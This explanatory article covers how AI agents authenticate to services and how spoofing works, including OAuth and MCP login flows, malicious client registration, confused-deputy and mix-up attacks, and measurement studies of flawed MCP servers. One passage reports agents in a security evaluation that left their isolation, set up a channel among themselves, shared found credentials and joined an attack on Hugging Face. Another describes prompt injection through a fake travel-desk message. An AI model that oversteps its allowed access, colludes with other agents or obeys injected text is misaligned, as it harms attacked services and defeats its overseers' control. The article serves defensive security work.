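# Identity and authentication for AI agents across services: how spoofing works and how trials test it

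## What it means for an AI agent to prove who it is

An AI agent is a language model with software around it, called the harness, that lets the model call tools and work through a task over many steps. Agent authentication means checking who such a system is and whom it acts for. Services, websites, people and other agents all have reason to check an agent this way, and the agent has reason to check them, since either side could be dealing with an impostor. Most of the difficulty arises because computer security's long-standing methods are for people and ordinary programs, and agents match neither very well.

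Suppose Ana, who works for a small firm in Lisbon, tells her agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference in Oslo and to spend no more than €900. The agent first logs in to a flight-booking tool that holds Ana's traveller profile and her firm's payment card. Before the tool issues a ticket, it has to verify that the program logging in acts for Ana. The agent then opens a hotel's website in a browser. The hotel may have different rules for people, search-engine crawlers and shopping agents, so it needs to tell them apart. A thief who runs a lookalike of the site can collect the card number from any agent that fails to notice. Partway through, someone claiming to be the firm's travel desk sends a message saying that the dates have moved and asking the agent to rebook and pay the difference to a new account. Finally, the agent hires a second agent, run by another company, to arrange the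 transfer from the airport. Ana's agent must decide whether the second agent belongs to that company, and the second agent must decide whether anyone named Ana has agreed to the charge.

Spoofing means getting a false identity claim accepted, and it can happen at any of these points.

### Claims, checks, permissions and delegation

An identity claim is a statement or label about who a party is, whether or not anyone has proved it. Examples include the statement "This is the travel desk", the sender line of an email, and the name an agent gives itself. Authentication is the check that the claim is true. Authorization is the later decision about what the identified party may do. For example, a booking tool can authenticate Ana's agent and still refuse it a business-class fare. Delegation passes limited authority from Ana (the principal, for whom the agent acts) to her agent, and perhaps from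 her agent to the one arranging the transfer, with the same spending limit.

Existing systems handle these jobs unevenly. At a webinar in November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated how well public digital infrastructure handles each one, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. She rated authenticating the person who approves an action as strong, establishing on whose behalf an agent acts as partial, and proving that someone may represent a company as weak. She said that confirming a specific action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built". She proposed a fuller record of each grant of authority, stating who the principal is, who made the grant, who will act, which acts it permits and within what limits, whether it is still valid, and whether the holder may pass it on. Ana's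 one-sentence instruction contains perhaps half of this information.

The ratings are one specialist's judgement of government services, but Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reached a similar ordering when they reviewed technical standards in *AI Identity*. They found that authentication was the most mature function, that standards covered single-step delegation reasonably well, and that no adequate standard existed for chains in which one agent passes authority to the next.

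### Secrets, signatures and fresh numbers

The simplest proof of identity is a shared secret. The booking service gives Ana's agent a long random string, keeps a record of it, and checks any string it later receives against that record. Passwords work this way, and so do API keys, the strings that services give to programs that call them. The agent proves its identity by handing over the secret, so anyone who sees it in transit or finds it in a log can use it too. A credential that works for whoever holds it is called a bearer token. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that bearer tokens and static API keys do not prove identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

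With a digital signature the secret never leaves its owner. The harness generates two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it gives out. To sign a message *m*, it computes a signature *s* from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then run a verification function:

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = true or false

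The result is true only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that message. If someone changes €400 to €4,000 in the text, verification fails. With sound algorithms and key sizes, no known method lets today's computers derive the private key from the public one. However, the mathematics does not tie a public key to a name. The service needs either an earlier registration, in which Ana's firm registered the key, or a certificate, in which a party the service already trusts has signed a statement that this key belongs to that name.

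A valid signature also doesn't prove that a message is new. An eavesdropper could record the agent's signed message "book one seat on Tuesday's flight" and send the same bytes again an hour later. The signature would still verify, so the attacker wouldn't need to forge anything or have the agent's key. Unless the service detected the repeat, Ana would end up with two seats. This is called replay, the reuse of a genuine proof outside the exchange its owner made it for.

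The usual cure is a challenge that nobody could have answered in advance.

1. The agent tells the service which identity it claims.
2. The service generates a fresh random number and sends it.
3. The agent's harness signs that number, together with the name of the service, and returns the signature.
4. The service verifies the signature with the public key on file, confirms that the number is the one it has just sent, and never accepts that number again.

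Replaying a recording of yesterday's login fails because the recorded response signs yesterday's number, and the service now expects a signature on a new one. If the number has 128 random bits, the chance that a new challenge matches one particular old one is 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>, roughly 1 in 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The signed text should also include the name of the service. Otherwise, an impostor site could forward a real service's challenge to the agent and use the answer to log in as the agent. Where the extra round trip would take too long, the harness can instead sign the current time and a single-use number that it generates, and the service then rejects any login that is stale or repeated.

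Proof of possession requires whoever presents a token to show that they also hold a secret key bound to it, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it. NIST recommends this kind of protection alongside OAuth, the common standard for issuing tokens that grant limited access.

A correct answer shows that something with access to the private key responded just now, but not that Ana wanted this purchase. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the biometrics company iProov, argued this at an industry conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. If a service has only a passkey (a login key stored on a device) or a password to go on, it cannot tell whether the human or the agent gave the approval. Forrest has an interest in making this argument because his company sells face checks, but he is correct.

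### Why human logins fit agents badly

Login systems for people check something the person knows (a password), something they have (a phone), or something they are (a face). An AI agent has no face, and it has a phone only if someone connects it to one. Any secret it uses to log in is data that anyone with access to the machine can copy in full.

The agent itself can also be copied. Otsuka and colleagues point out that many instances of the same model can run at once, and that without some tie to hardware, nothing ensures that any of them is unique. By default, an agent may also keep no memory between sessions. Whether an agent is the same one as yesterday can therefore have several defensible answers, depending on whether "agent" means the model, its configuration or the running process. Workload identity, a family of standards from cloud computing, deals with the running process.

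Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, tried to extend its catalogue of identity risks to agents and found that it needed a separate one. Agents can exist for seconds or indefinitely, and both extremes create risks. A credential that outlasts a short-lived agent lies dormant until somebody finds it. A long-lived agent can undergo what Kantara calls identity drift, in which its capabilities grow while the trust others place in it stays unchanged.

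Nearly everyone takes the shortcut of giving the agent the user's own password. This works immediately, but the booking service can't tell Ana from her agent. NIST objects mainly because this undermines accountability. If the agent buys the wrong ticket, the record shows that Ana bought it. Such a record is of little use in payments or health care, where a party must not be able to deny a transaction afterwards. An agent that runs under Ana's user account on her laptop raises the same problem without a password being typed, because it inherits her permissions. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) add in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that an agent may alternate between acting for a user and acting on its own, and a borrowed login cannot show which it is doing. They also note that agents that operate a browser or screen directly bypass the controls services have built into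 their APIs.

Agents appear to borrow or share credentials as normal practice. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. The results of such surveys depend heavily on who answers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

John Fiske, who chairs Kantara's discussion group on identity risk, considers agents that pose as human users one of the biggest dangers. His example is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI agents during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. According to the evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up a channel between themselves, and around 700 joined the attack. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information. The attack illustrates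 the risk of bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them, more than the risk of agents posing as people.

### Why the model is a weak checker

A language model cannot reliably tell who sent a message by reading it. The model receives the developer's standing instructions, Ana's request, the hotel's web page and the note from the supposed travel desk as one stream of text. The harness marks where each piece came from, and developers train models to give more weight to some sources than to others, but this is a learned tendency and can fail. If the note begins "From: travel desk", nothing in those words shows whether the claim is true. Nor can a model dependably verify a signature by reading it, because verification takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers, which ordinary code in the harness can do almost instantly.

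Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts text where a model will read it, so that the model treats the text as instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker writes to the agent, and indirect when the text is in a web page, file or message that the agent fetches.

Cryptography does not stop an agent from taking a stranger's orders from a web page. The agent still holds its genuine keys and will answer every challenge correctly. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for any program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. The defence is to take the decision away from the model where possible. Ana's €900 limit, for example, belongs in code that refuses any larger payment, even if the model requests one. But such rules cannot settle every case. If the desk has no key to sign with and the harness has no other check, the model has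 to judge whether a plausible request to change the dates is genuine.

Experiments measure how often an agent or service misjudges who it is dealing with, and four terms recur in the results. The attack success rate is the share of spoofing attempts that produce a forbidden effect defined in advance, such as a payment to the wrong account. A false acceptance occurs when the agent or service trusts an impostor, and a false rejection occurs when it refuses a genuine party, for instance when Ana's agent ignores a real correction from Ana. A benign control is a matched run with a genuine party or no attack, which shows how the agent behaves without spoofing.

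A trial can have a false acceptance without a successful attack, as when the model accepts an impostor posing as the travel desk but the harness blocks the payment. An agent that refused everyone would never accept an impostor, but it would also fail at legitimate tasks such as booking a flight.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST, the US federal standards agency, has been gathering evidence on these problems since the start of 2026. In January its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on the security of agents in general (Monsanto, 2026, *NIST wants your help to secure AI agents*). NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products, runs a separate project on identity. The project began on February 5 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth,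 Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

Their reason was that agents that decide for themselves could multiply the number and range of automatic actions, which programs have taken for well over a decade. Organisations do not yet know how to apply identification, authentication and authorization to these agents. Much of the paper consists of questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how keys should be issued and revoked, and how anyone can grant an agent the least privilege it needs when its actions are hard to predict. The proposed scope covered only agents inside enterprises and left external agents from untrusted sources for later. It would have included Ana's agent when it used her firm's own tools, but not the outside agent that arranges her transfer.

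Comments closed on April 2. In the abstract for his conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST's digital identity lead, Galluzzo (2026), reported over 600 formal responses. According to Biometric Update's conference report, he spoke of around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached.

The blog post of August 27, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, drew on those comments. It describes five practices that they regard as old mistakes returning: sharing credentials with agents, using long-lived keys and tokens, granting access that is too broad, running agents under local user accounts, and relying too much on human approval. They argue that an agent which asks for approval too often trains its user to click "allow" without reading, much as attackers wear people down with repeated login prompts until they approve one. They also warn that the mechanism an agent uses to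 ask its user for more information can be used to ask for a password. Their main recommendation is that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it. They concede that this is harder with consumers, because a company has little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer.

NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses as well. In October it published a second post, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. Under its ten tenets, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent is an accountable identity distinct from the people it works for, its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions are recorded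 where it cannot alter them. The tenets also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

The main disagreement is over whether those standards can be adapted to fit agents. Galluzzo says most respondents favour adapting them over starting afresh, and the August post supports that approach. Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems for agents must be designed from first principles, not extended from those for humans. Their own review weakens this claim somewhat, because it rates short-lived credentials for running software, which grew out of existing practice, as ready for production. Their case is stronger for long chains of delegation and for the question of whether an agent will do what its principal meant. The NCCoE project has yet to produce its practice guide with worked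 examples. In November 2026 its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments, now on a rolling basis ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI).

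## How an agent logs in to tools and services

Ana's agent could reach the flight-booking tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. The MCP client is the part of the harness that sends requests, and the MCP server is the program that offers the tools. A local server runs on Ana's computer and reads any credentials it needs from the computer's settings. A remote server answers over the web, where anyone can send it a request, so it has to check who sent it.

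At launch, MCP left login entirely to developers. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) lists the revisions since then. In March 2025 the protocol adopted OAuth 2.1, the draft successor to OAuth 2.0. In June 2025 it restricted each token to one server, and in November 2025 it added a new way for clients to identify themselves. The July 2026 revision, still the latest in mid-November, made that the preferred method and added a check on who issued a login response. The current login rules are in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), dated July 28. Remote servers should follow them, but they remain optional, and a server with no login can still conform to MCP.

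### One login, step by step

With OAuth, Ana does not have to give the agent her password. A typical MCP deployment involves more than a user and an application (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). Ana's case involves four parties: Ana, her agent's MCP client, the booking company's MCP server, and an authorization server, which logs Ana in and issues tokens. The booking company may run the authorization server itself or have another firm run it.

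The client first sends a request with no token. The MCP server rejects it with the status code 401 and returns the address of a small file that lists the authorization servers it accepts. The client downloads this file, then a second one from the authorization server that describes that server's addresses and the methods it supports. HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, proves that each file came from the domain in its address, but not that the domain belongs to the company Ana had in mind. A tool server with an imitated name can hold a valid certificate for that name.

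Next the client needs a client ID, which the authorization server uses to recognise it and identify it to Ana. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets an order of preference. If the client already has an ID from an earlier registration, it uses that. Otherwise it presents the address of a public file about itself, called a Client ID Metadata Document. If the authorization server does not support these documents, the client can use dynamic client registration instead. It sends its name and return addresses to a registration endpoint and gets an ID back. Open dynamic registration does not verify who is registering. A metadata document proves that whoever controls its web address published the details, but not that the program citing them came from the same publisher.

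The client then opens the authorization server's page in Ana's browser. The request includes the client ID, the tool server the token is for, the permissions requested (called scopes in OAuth), and the return address for the browser. Ana logs in and approves. The authorization server now has evidence that someone with Ana's login approved the request, but she may not have read the page, or may have been tricked into opening it, as in consent phishing. Her approval also doesn't include the €900 limit unless the booking company offers a scope with a spending cap.

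At work, Ana may never see this page. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an MCP extension, stable since June 2026, that lets an organisation grant access to tool servers through its identity provider, the system that logs its employees in. Ana would log in once and find the approved servers connected. The firm approves access for her, which removes many consent prompts but also one of her chances to notice an unfamiliar client.

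After approval, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived authorization code, which the client will exchange for a token. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision added a check at this point. The authorization server should include its own identifier, the issuer, in the response, and the client compares this character by character with the issuer it recorded before opening the browser. This defends against mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who runs one authorization server gets the client to send that server a code issued by a legitimate one. *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, by the security vendor Tigera, explains that the danger is greater here than in ordinary web logins because one MCP client may deal with a dozen authorization servers at once, many of which it discovered only while running. For now, if an authorization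 server neither sends the issuer nor advertises that it does, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect a future revision to make sending the issuer compulsory.

The code has travelled through a browser, where another program might have copied it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes such a copy useless. Before opening the browser, the client generates a long random string, the verifier *v*, and sends the authorization server only its hash:

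*c* = SHA-256(*v*)

A hash function turns any input into a value of fixed length, and no known method can recover a long random *v* from *c*. The authorization server stores *c* with the code. To redeem the code, the client must send the verifier *v*, which the server hashes and compares with *c*. Someone who has seen only the code and *c* cannot supply *v*. PKCE ties the code to whoever began the login, but it does not show which agent that is. An impostor that starts its own login generates its own verifier and always passes the check. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to stop if the authorization server's metadata does not show support for PKCE.

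The client exchanges the code for an access token. It names the booking tool both when it asks for approval and when it redeems the code, so that the authorization server can make that tool the token's audience, the only server where the token is valid. The booking tool must reject tokens with any other audience. Without this rule, a dishonest hotel tool could take the token that Ana's agent gives it and use it to book flights. The rule works only if the authorization server sets the audience, and some servers may ignore the tool name that clients are required to send.

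The client now repeats its original request with the token in a header, and it must include the token in every later request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, is for this server, and covers the requested operation. A valid token proves that the authorization server granted this access, but it doesn't prove who sent the request, because anyone who holds a bearer token can use it. Under the July revision, a client should also give its name with each request, but the name is unsigned and can be faked, like the sender line of an email.

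When the token expires, the server returns another 401. The client may have a refresh token, a longer-lived credential it can exchange for new access tokens without asking Ana again. Expiry limits how long a copied access token works, but a renewed token does not show that Ana still wants the agent to have access. If the agent needs a permission that its token lacks, the server returns a 403 and lists the missing scopes. The client then requests a token with both the old scopes and the new ones, so an agent's permissions can grow during a long task.

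### Clients that register under a trusted name

Tool servers use dynamic registration because their operators cannot know in advance every desktop program, code editor and hosted agent that might connect, and registering each client with each server by hand would take far too long. But open registration lets applicants choose any client name. An attacker can register under the name of a well-known assistant, with a return address they control, and send Ana a link to the authorization server's genuine consent page. If she recognises the name and approves, her browser sends the authorization code to the attacker. PKCE does not protect her, because the attacker started the login.

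With a metadata document, the client ID is a web address. The authorization server downloads the file at that address, checks that the ID in the file matches the address exactly, and accepts only the return addresses that the file lists. An attacker cannot add a return address to a well-known company's file without breaking into the company's website. The Model Context Protocol proposal for these documents bases trust on the client's web domain and lets each server's operator accept clients from any domain or only from those on a list.

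A stranger can still publish a file at a lookalike domain and write a famous name in it. If the consent page shows only the name, Ana is hardly safer than before, so operators who accept any domain need to show the domain prominently.

Desktop programs are harder to verify because they usually ask the browser to return to *localhost*, an address on the user's own computer, where the program waits for the code. Other programs on the same computer can wait there too. One of them could cite the genuine client's public metadata document and begin a login under that client's name, and every check on the document would succeed. The Model Context Protocol rules state that metadata documents alone cannot prevent this. They require authorization servers to display the hostname of the return address, recommend an extra warning when a client lists only localhost addresses, and allow servers to demand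 attestation, a signed statement from a trusted party about the program. The protocol also gives clients the option of signing their token requests with a private key. This works for a client that runs on its maker's servers, but a key built into every downloaded copy of a desktop program would not stay secret for long.

Metadata documents also create a new risk, because the authorization server has to fetch a file from an address that a stranger supplies. An attacker could supply an address inside the operator's private network and make the server send requests there. Operators therefore need to restrict which addresses the server will fetch from.

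An attacker can abuse redirects without using a false name. If the authorization server does not compare return addresses exactly, the attacker can take a legitimate client's login request, substitute another return address and receive the authorization code. To prevent this, the server should require an exact match with a registered address. Clients should also send a random value, called *state*, with the request and discard any response that does not contain it, which stops an attacker from injecting a response to a login that the client never began. Neither measure stops an impostor that uses the same localhost address as the real client.

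### Shared keys compared with OAuth

Many operators avoid this by handing out an API key. Zuplo's *MCP authentication*, a guide from a company that sells API management software, estimates that a key takes an afternoon's work and OAuth takes days, most of them spent on the authorization server. Keys also work with every agent toolkit in the guide, while Zuplo's *OAuth 2.1 authentication for MCP servers* explains that the OAuth login fails in frameworks whose settings accept only an address and fixed headers. But OAuth has a commercial advantage because only servers that use it can be listed in the connector directories of ChatGPT and Claude.

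A key is a reasonable choice for one developer who calls her own server. When several agents share a key, the server cannot tell which of them made a call, and revoking the key cuts all of them off. A typical key also works until someone replaces it and carries every permission of the account behind it. An OAuth token can be limited to one user, one client, one server, a few scopes and a short time, and the operator can cut off one client without affecting the rest. A thief can use either credential. With ordinary OAuth, a stolen token does less harm than a stolen key, but the server is no better able to identify who is presenting it.

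### Stolen tokens and proof of possession

The Model Context Protocol rules recommend short-lived access tokens to limit the damage if tokens leak from a client's storage or a server's caches and logs. For clients that cannot store a secret securely, the authorization server must also replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. If Ana's agent and a thief both try to use the same refresh token, the later attempt reveals the theft. But a thief who steals an access token valid for an hour can still use it for up to an hour, and software can make several purchases a minute.

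Proof of possession, which ties the token to a secret key, is a stronger remedy. One method is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The client generates a key pair, and the authorization server binds the token to a hash of the public key. With every request, the client then signs a short statement:

proof = Sign(private key; method, address, time, single-use number, hash of the token)

The tool server verifies the signature and checks that the key is the one bound to the token. It rejects stale proofs and can also reject repeated ones. But the signature doesn't cover the body of the request. MCP clients send their tool calls to a server as the same kind of request to the same address, so a DPoP proof doesn't show whether the client asked for one seat or five. The client and server still rely on the encrypted connection to protect the contents from tampering.

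Mutual TLS binds the token in a similar way within that connection. In ordinary HTTPS only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client presents one too, and the token works only over a connection made with that certificate. Someone has to issue, install and renew the certificates, so this suits a company's own agents better than Ana's assistant. According to Zuplo, no chat or desktop client has a setting for a certificate.

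MCP's core rules require neither method, and they specify that clients send tokens in bearer form. An operator who wants proof of possession has to add it and use clients that support it. The wider standard, OAuth, may change too. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the OAuth working group held a series of meetings in September 2026, with more planned for October, to discuss whether long-standing assumptions still hold as cryptographic protection becomes more important and agents act with less human involvement. She stresses that discussing a proposal does not make it a standard.

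Even with better support, both methods would show only that whoever presents the token holds the same key as whoever obtained it. If an impostor obtains the token by deceiving Ana at the consent page, the authorization server binds it to the impostor's key, and every proof will be valid. Malicious software inside Ana's harness can also get the harness to sign its requests without stealing her key.

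### The confused deputy

A tool server often has to log in to another service. Suppose Ana's agent uses a calendar tool that a software firm runs on top of another company's calendar service. The tool server accepts the agent's token, then calls the calendar service with a different credential. An attacker who cannot reach Ana's calendar directly may be able to get the tool server to access it for them, which makes the server a confused deputy.

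An attacker can use Ana's earlier consent to get into her calendar. The tool server uses one fixed client ID at the calendar company for all its users, and because Ana has approved that ID before, the calendar company may skip its consent page the next time. The attacker registers a new client with the tool server and leads Ana's browser into a login for that client. The calendar company recognises the ID and issues a code without asking her. The tool server then completes the login and gives the attacker's client access to her calendar. To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol rules require a tool server that uses a fixed client ID in this way to get Ana's consent for each dynamically registered client before forwarding her to the calendar company. This defence depends on Ana noticing that something is wrong with the client, whose name the attacker may have chosen.

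It can also happen after login, if a server accepts tokens that were meant for another server or forwards the token it received to the service behind it. Each service would then depend on checks that the other may not have made. MCP forbids both practices. The tool server must check the audience of every incoming token and use a separate token, issued by the calendar company's authorization server, to call the calendar service. Separate tokens prevent a credential for one service from being used at another. However, the tool server now holds calendar credentials for many users and must select the caller's credential on every call.

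### Authorization reused for a different caller

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, studied servers that fail to do this. They call it caller identity confusion when a user authorizes a server once and the server stores that authorization and reuses it for later callers, whoever they are. An attacker needs only to reach a server that somebody else has already authorized, without stealing a credential. In two of their examples, servers for the messaging service Slack and for Amazon's cloud billing data logged in once at start-up with powerful credentials, then used them for every call.

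The researchers collected 6,137 server projects written in Python and JavaScript from two public datasets. They built a program, MCPAuthChecker, that traces the code from the start of a tool call to sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file, and looks for an authorization check along the way. Where the code contained a check but its effect was unclear, the program ran the server and made test calls. It classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. Popular projects did no better. About 35% of those with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer.

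The 46.4% of servers classed as insecure covers much more than confusion between callers. Of these, 1,279 had no authorization check at all, and 1,639 had partial checks or checks that relied on information held in memory. Only 242 plainly authorized once and reused the stored result (the classes overlap). The breakdown lists 2,554 of the 6,137 servers as secure and puts 737 in neither group, so the insecure share of servers with a verdict is nearer 53%. The insecure count could also be too high, because the researchers' program missed 7.7% of authorization logic in Python and 9.9% in JavaScript when tested on sample projects, and each miss could make a safe server look unsafe.

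The datasets consist of source code, not running services, so the study shows how many projects would be unsafe if strangers could call them, but not how many of them strangers can actually reach. The same code needs to tell callers apart when it runs at a public address, but has little need to on Ana's laptop if only her own harness can reach it. A smaller check of 87 widely used MCP projects gives a better idea of the severity. The researchers found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Others had already reported two of these, and the maintainers of a third had released a fix.

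Huang and colleagues propose tying each session to its caller during MCP's opening handshake. Their sample code compares a stored client ID with a name that the caller supplies, which an impostor could copy. The proposal also no longer fits the current protocol, because the July 2026 revision removed both the handshake and protocol-level sessions. A server now has to identify the user from the token in each request and look up only that user's credentials. Dhamsania adds that servers should fetch credentials at the time of each call, because credentials loaded at start-up stay in the server's memory, where nobody can effectively revoke them.

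Correct lookup distinguishes Ana from other users, but it may not distinguish her agents from one another. Two agents that share her login and the same client ID present equivalent tokens. If an attacker takes over one of them, the server has no basis for treating it differently from the other.

### Flaws in live remote servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested running servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026). To find them, they searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines, for text and headers typical of MCP. This gave 28,715 distinct addresses. They sent each an MCP opening message, and 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one false match.

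Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication, 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled appeared to be tests or demonstrations. One was a company's internal customer database, which anyone could query for the names, phone numbers and addresses in more than 5,000 records.

To avoid registering by hand at each server, the researchers tested only OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration. They found 1,118 of these, then removed 387 duplicates, 32 that turned out to require no authentication, 573 that they could not test and seven that behaved abnormally, which left 119. Of the 573 they could not test, 316 were behind strict corporate access controls, so the sample probably underrepresents the best-guarded servers. At 81 of the 119, the MCP server also logged in to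 another service on the user's behalf, like the calendar tool.

The researchers connected to the servers with VS Code Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and recorded the traffic. Their software grouped the messages into complete logins, keeping the agent's login to the MCP server separate from the MCP server's login to the service behind it. Some flaws were visible in the recordings. To find others, the software sent altered requests, such as ones with a different return address, and the researchers inspected the consent pages themselves. They used their own accounts and avoided any step that would expose real users' data. They confirmed 325 of the software's 379 alerts by hand and found one flaw it had missed.

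| What the server did wrong | Servers (of 119) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Let anonymous clients register any return address | 114 | 95.8% |
| Accepted logins without PKCE or with a weak form of it | 81 | 68.1% |
| Did not show the return address on the consent page | 72 | 60.5% |
| Accepted return addresses that did not match the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
| Accepted client IDs that nobody had registered | 12 | 10.1% |
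| Required PKCE from the agent but omitted it in its own login to another service | 12 | 10.1% |
| Trusted a return address inside data that an attacker could alter | 7 | 5.9% |
| Accepted the same authorization code more than once | 6 | 5.0% |
| Used a missing or predictable *state* value | 3 | 2.5% |

Every one of the 119 servers had at least one flaw. (The counts in the table add up to 335, ten more than the total that the researchers report.)

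Some flaws are far more serious in combination. One server for editing documents accepted a substituted return address and did not require PKCE, so an attacker who persuaded a user to approve a login could receive the code, exchange it for a token and take over the account. An MCP server for managing databases put a return address inside the *state* value when it logged in to another service, and did not check that the value came back unchanged. An attacker who altered the value could have the user's code forwarded to a different address.

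Zhou and colleagues sent the vendors reports of the flaws that had practical consequences, with steps to reproduce them and suggested fixes. Several vendors confirmed the reports. Nine flaws received CVE identifiers, the public catalogue numbers for known vulnerabilities. Seven of these involved registration with a malicious return address.

The finding that every tested server was flawed is less serious than it sounds. It rests largely on the 114 servers that let anonymous clients register any return address, which open registration allows unless the operator restricts it. The researchers tested only servers with dynamic registration, so their sample was bound to include many of these. An attacker would still have to get a user to approve the login. The result cannot be extended to the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise dynamic registration, and the 119 tested servers make up less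 than 5% of all the OAuth servers found.

The PKCE figure is stronger evidence of neglect, because MCP had required PKCE since March 2025. Even on PKCE, though, MCP servers may not be much worse than other OAuth systems. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 OAuth login providers, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed and 43% of those that supported PKCE accepted a downgrade.

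The search engines also miss servers on private networks and behind firewalls or content delivery networks, and the testing software detects only the flaws the researchers wrote rules for. So the study gives no reliable rate of flaws for MCP as a whole. It does show that many operators set up enough of OAuth for logins to work but left out checks that make logins safe.

The researchers recommend that operators restrict registration, refuse logins without PKCE, always show the return address, and keep routing data on the server, where nobody can alter it. They also urge MCP to favour metadata documents more strongly, saying that it gives them only "MAY" status. But Model Context Protocol (2025), the November revision in force at the time, already said that clients and authorization servers should support these documents, and gave the weaker status to dynamic registration. The July 2026 revision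 deprecated dynamic registration, so new implementations should not adopt it. Model Context Protocol policy requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so dynamic registration will remain part of the standard until at least July 2027.

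## How an agent shows which agent it is and for whom it acts

When Ana's agent presents an OAuth token, the booking tool can check what access Ana approved, but it may not be able to tell Ana from her agent, or one of her agents from another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets a higher standard, under which a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for what it is doing. The agent therefore needs its own credential as well as evidence of Ana's consent.

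### Acting as Ana and acting for Ana

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for trading one token for another, defines two ways for a program to use the rights of a user, Ana. In impersonation, the program receives a token that identifies only Ana, and the service cannot tell the program from her. Ana may have agreed to this, so the term does not imply deceit, and the token may work only for a short time or a single use. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token names both Ana and the program.

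With delegation, a service's records show that an agent paid on Ana's behalf, not that she paid herself. The service can then block that agent without blocking Ana, or set a lower payment limit for agents than for people.

To get a delegated token, an agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Ana, and an actor token, which represents the agent. If it sends only the subject token, delegation is impossible. Even if it sends both tokens, the authorization server decides whether the new token will identify both Ana and the agent, so the agent can prove its identity and still receive a token that doesn't identify the agent.

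### One hotel payment through two agents

Suppose Ana's travel agent has found a hotel room in Oslo for €380. The agent doesn't handle payments, so it passes the job to a payment agent, which calls the service that charges the card. An authorization server run by Ana's firm issues a new token at each step.

| Token | Who presents it | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actor | Where it works | Permission |
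|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Travel agent | Ana | None (the client ID names the travel agent) | None | Booking tools | Travel costs up to €900 |
| 2 | Travel agent | Ana | Travel agent | None | Payment agent | One hotel payment up to €400 |
| 3 | Payment agent | Ana | Payment agent | Travel agent | Payment service | €380 to this hotel, once |

The travel agent gets token 2 by sending the authorization server token 1 and its own credential. The payment agent then sends token 2 and its own credential to get token 3. In simplified form, the identity fields of token 3 are:

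```
"sub": "ana",
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" }
}
```

The outer *act* field names the agent acting now, and the *act* field nested inside it names the previous agent. A token can also carry a *may_act* field, which names a party allowed to act for Ana. The authorization server can use this field to refuse a token exchange by an agent it doesn't name.

The permissions in the table shrink at every step, but the standard does not require this. It only suggests restricting scopes and lifetimes to limit abuse, and the authorization server decides whether to do so. The €400 limit, like the €900 limit, needs a scope or field that the service supports.

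The payment service can verify that the authorization server signed token 3, that the token is current and meant for this service, and that it allows the payment agent to pay €380 on Ana's behalf. If the payment agent also proves that it holds a key bound to the token, the service has evidence that the sender is not someone who stole a copy of the token.

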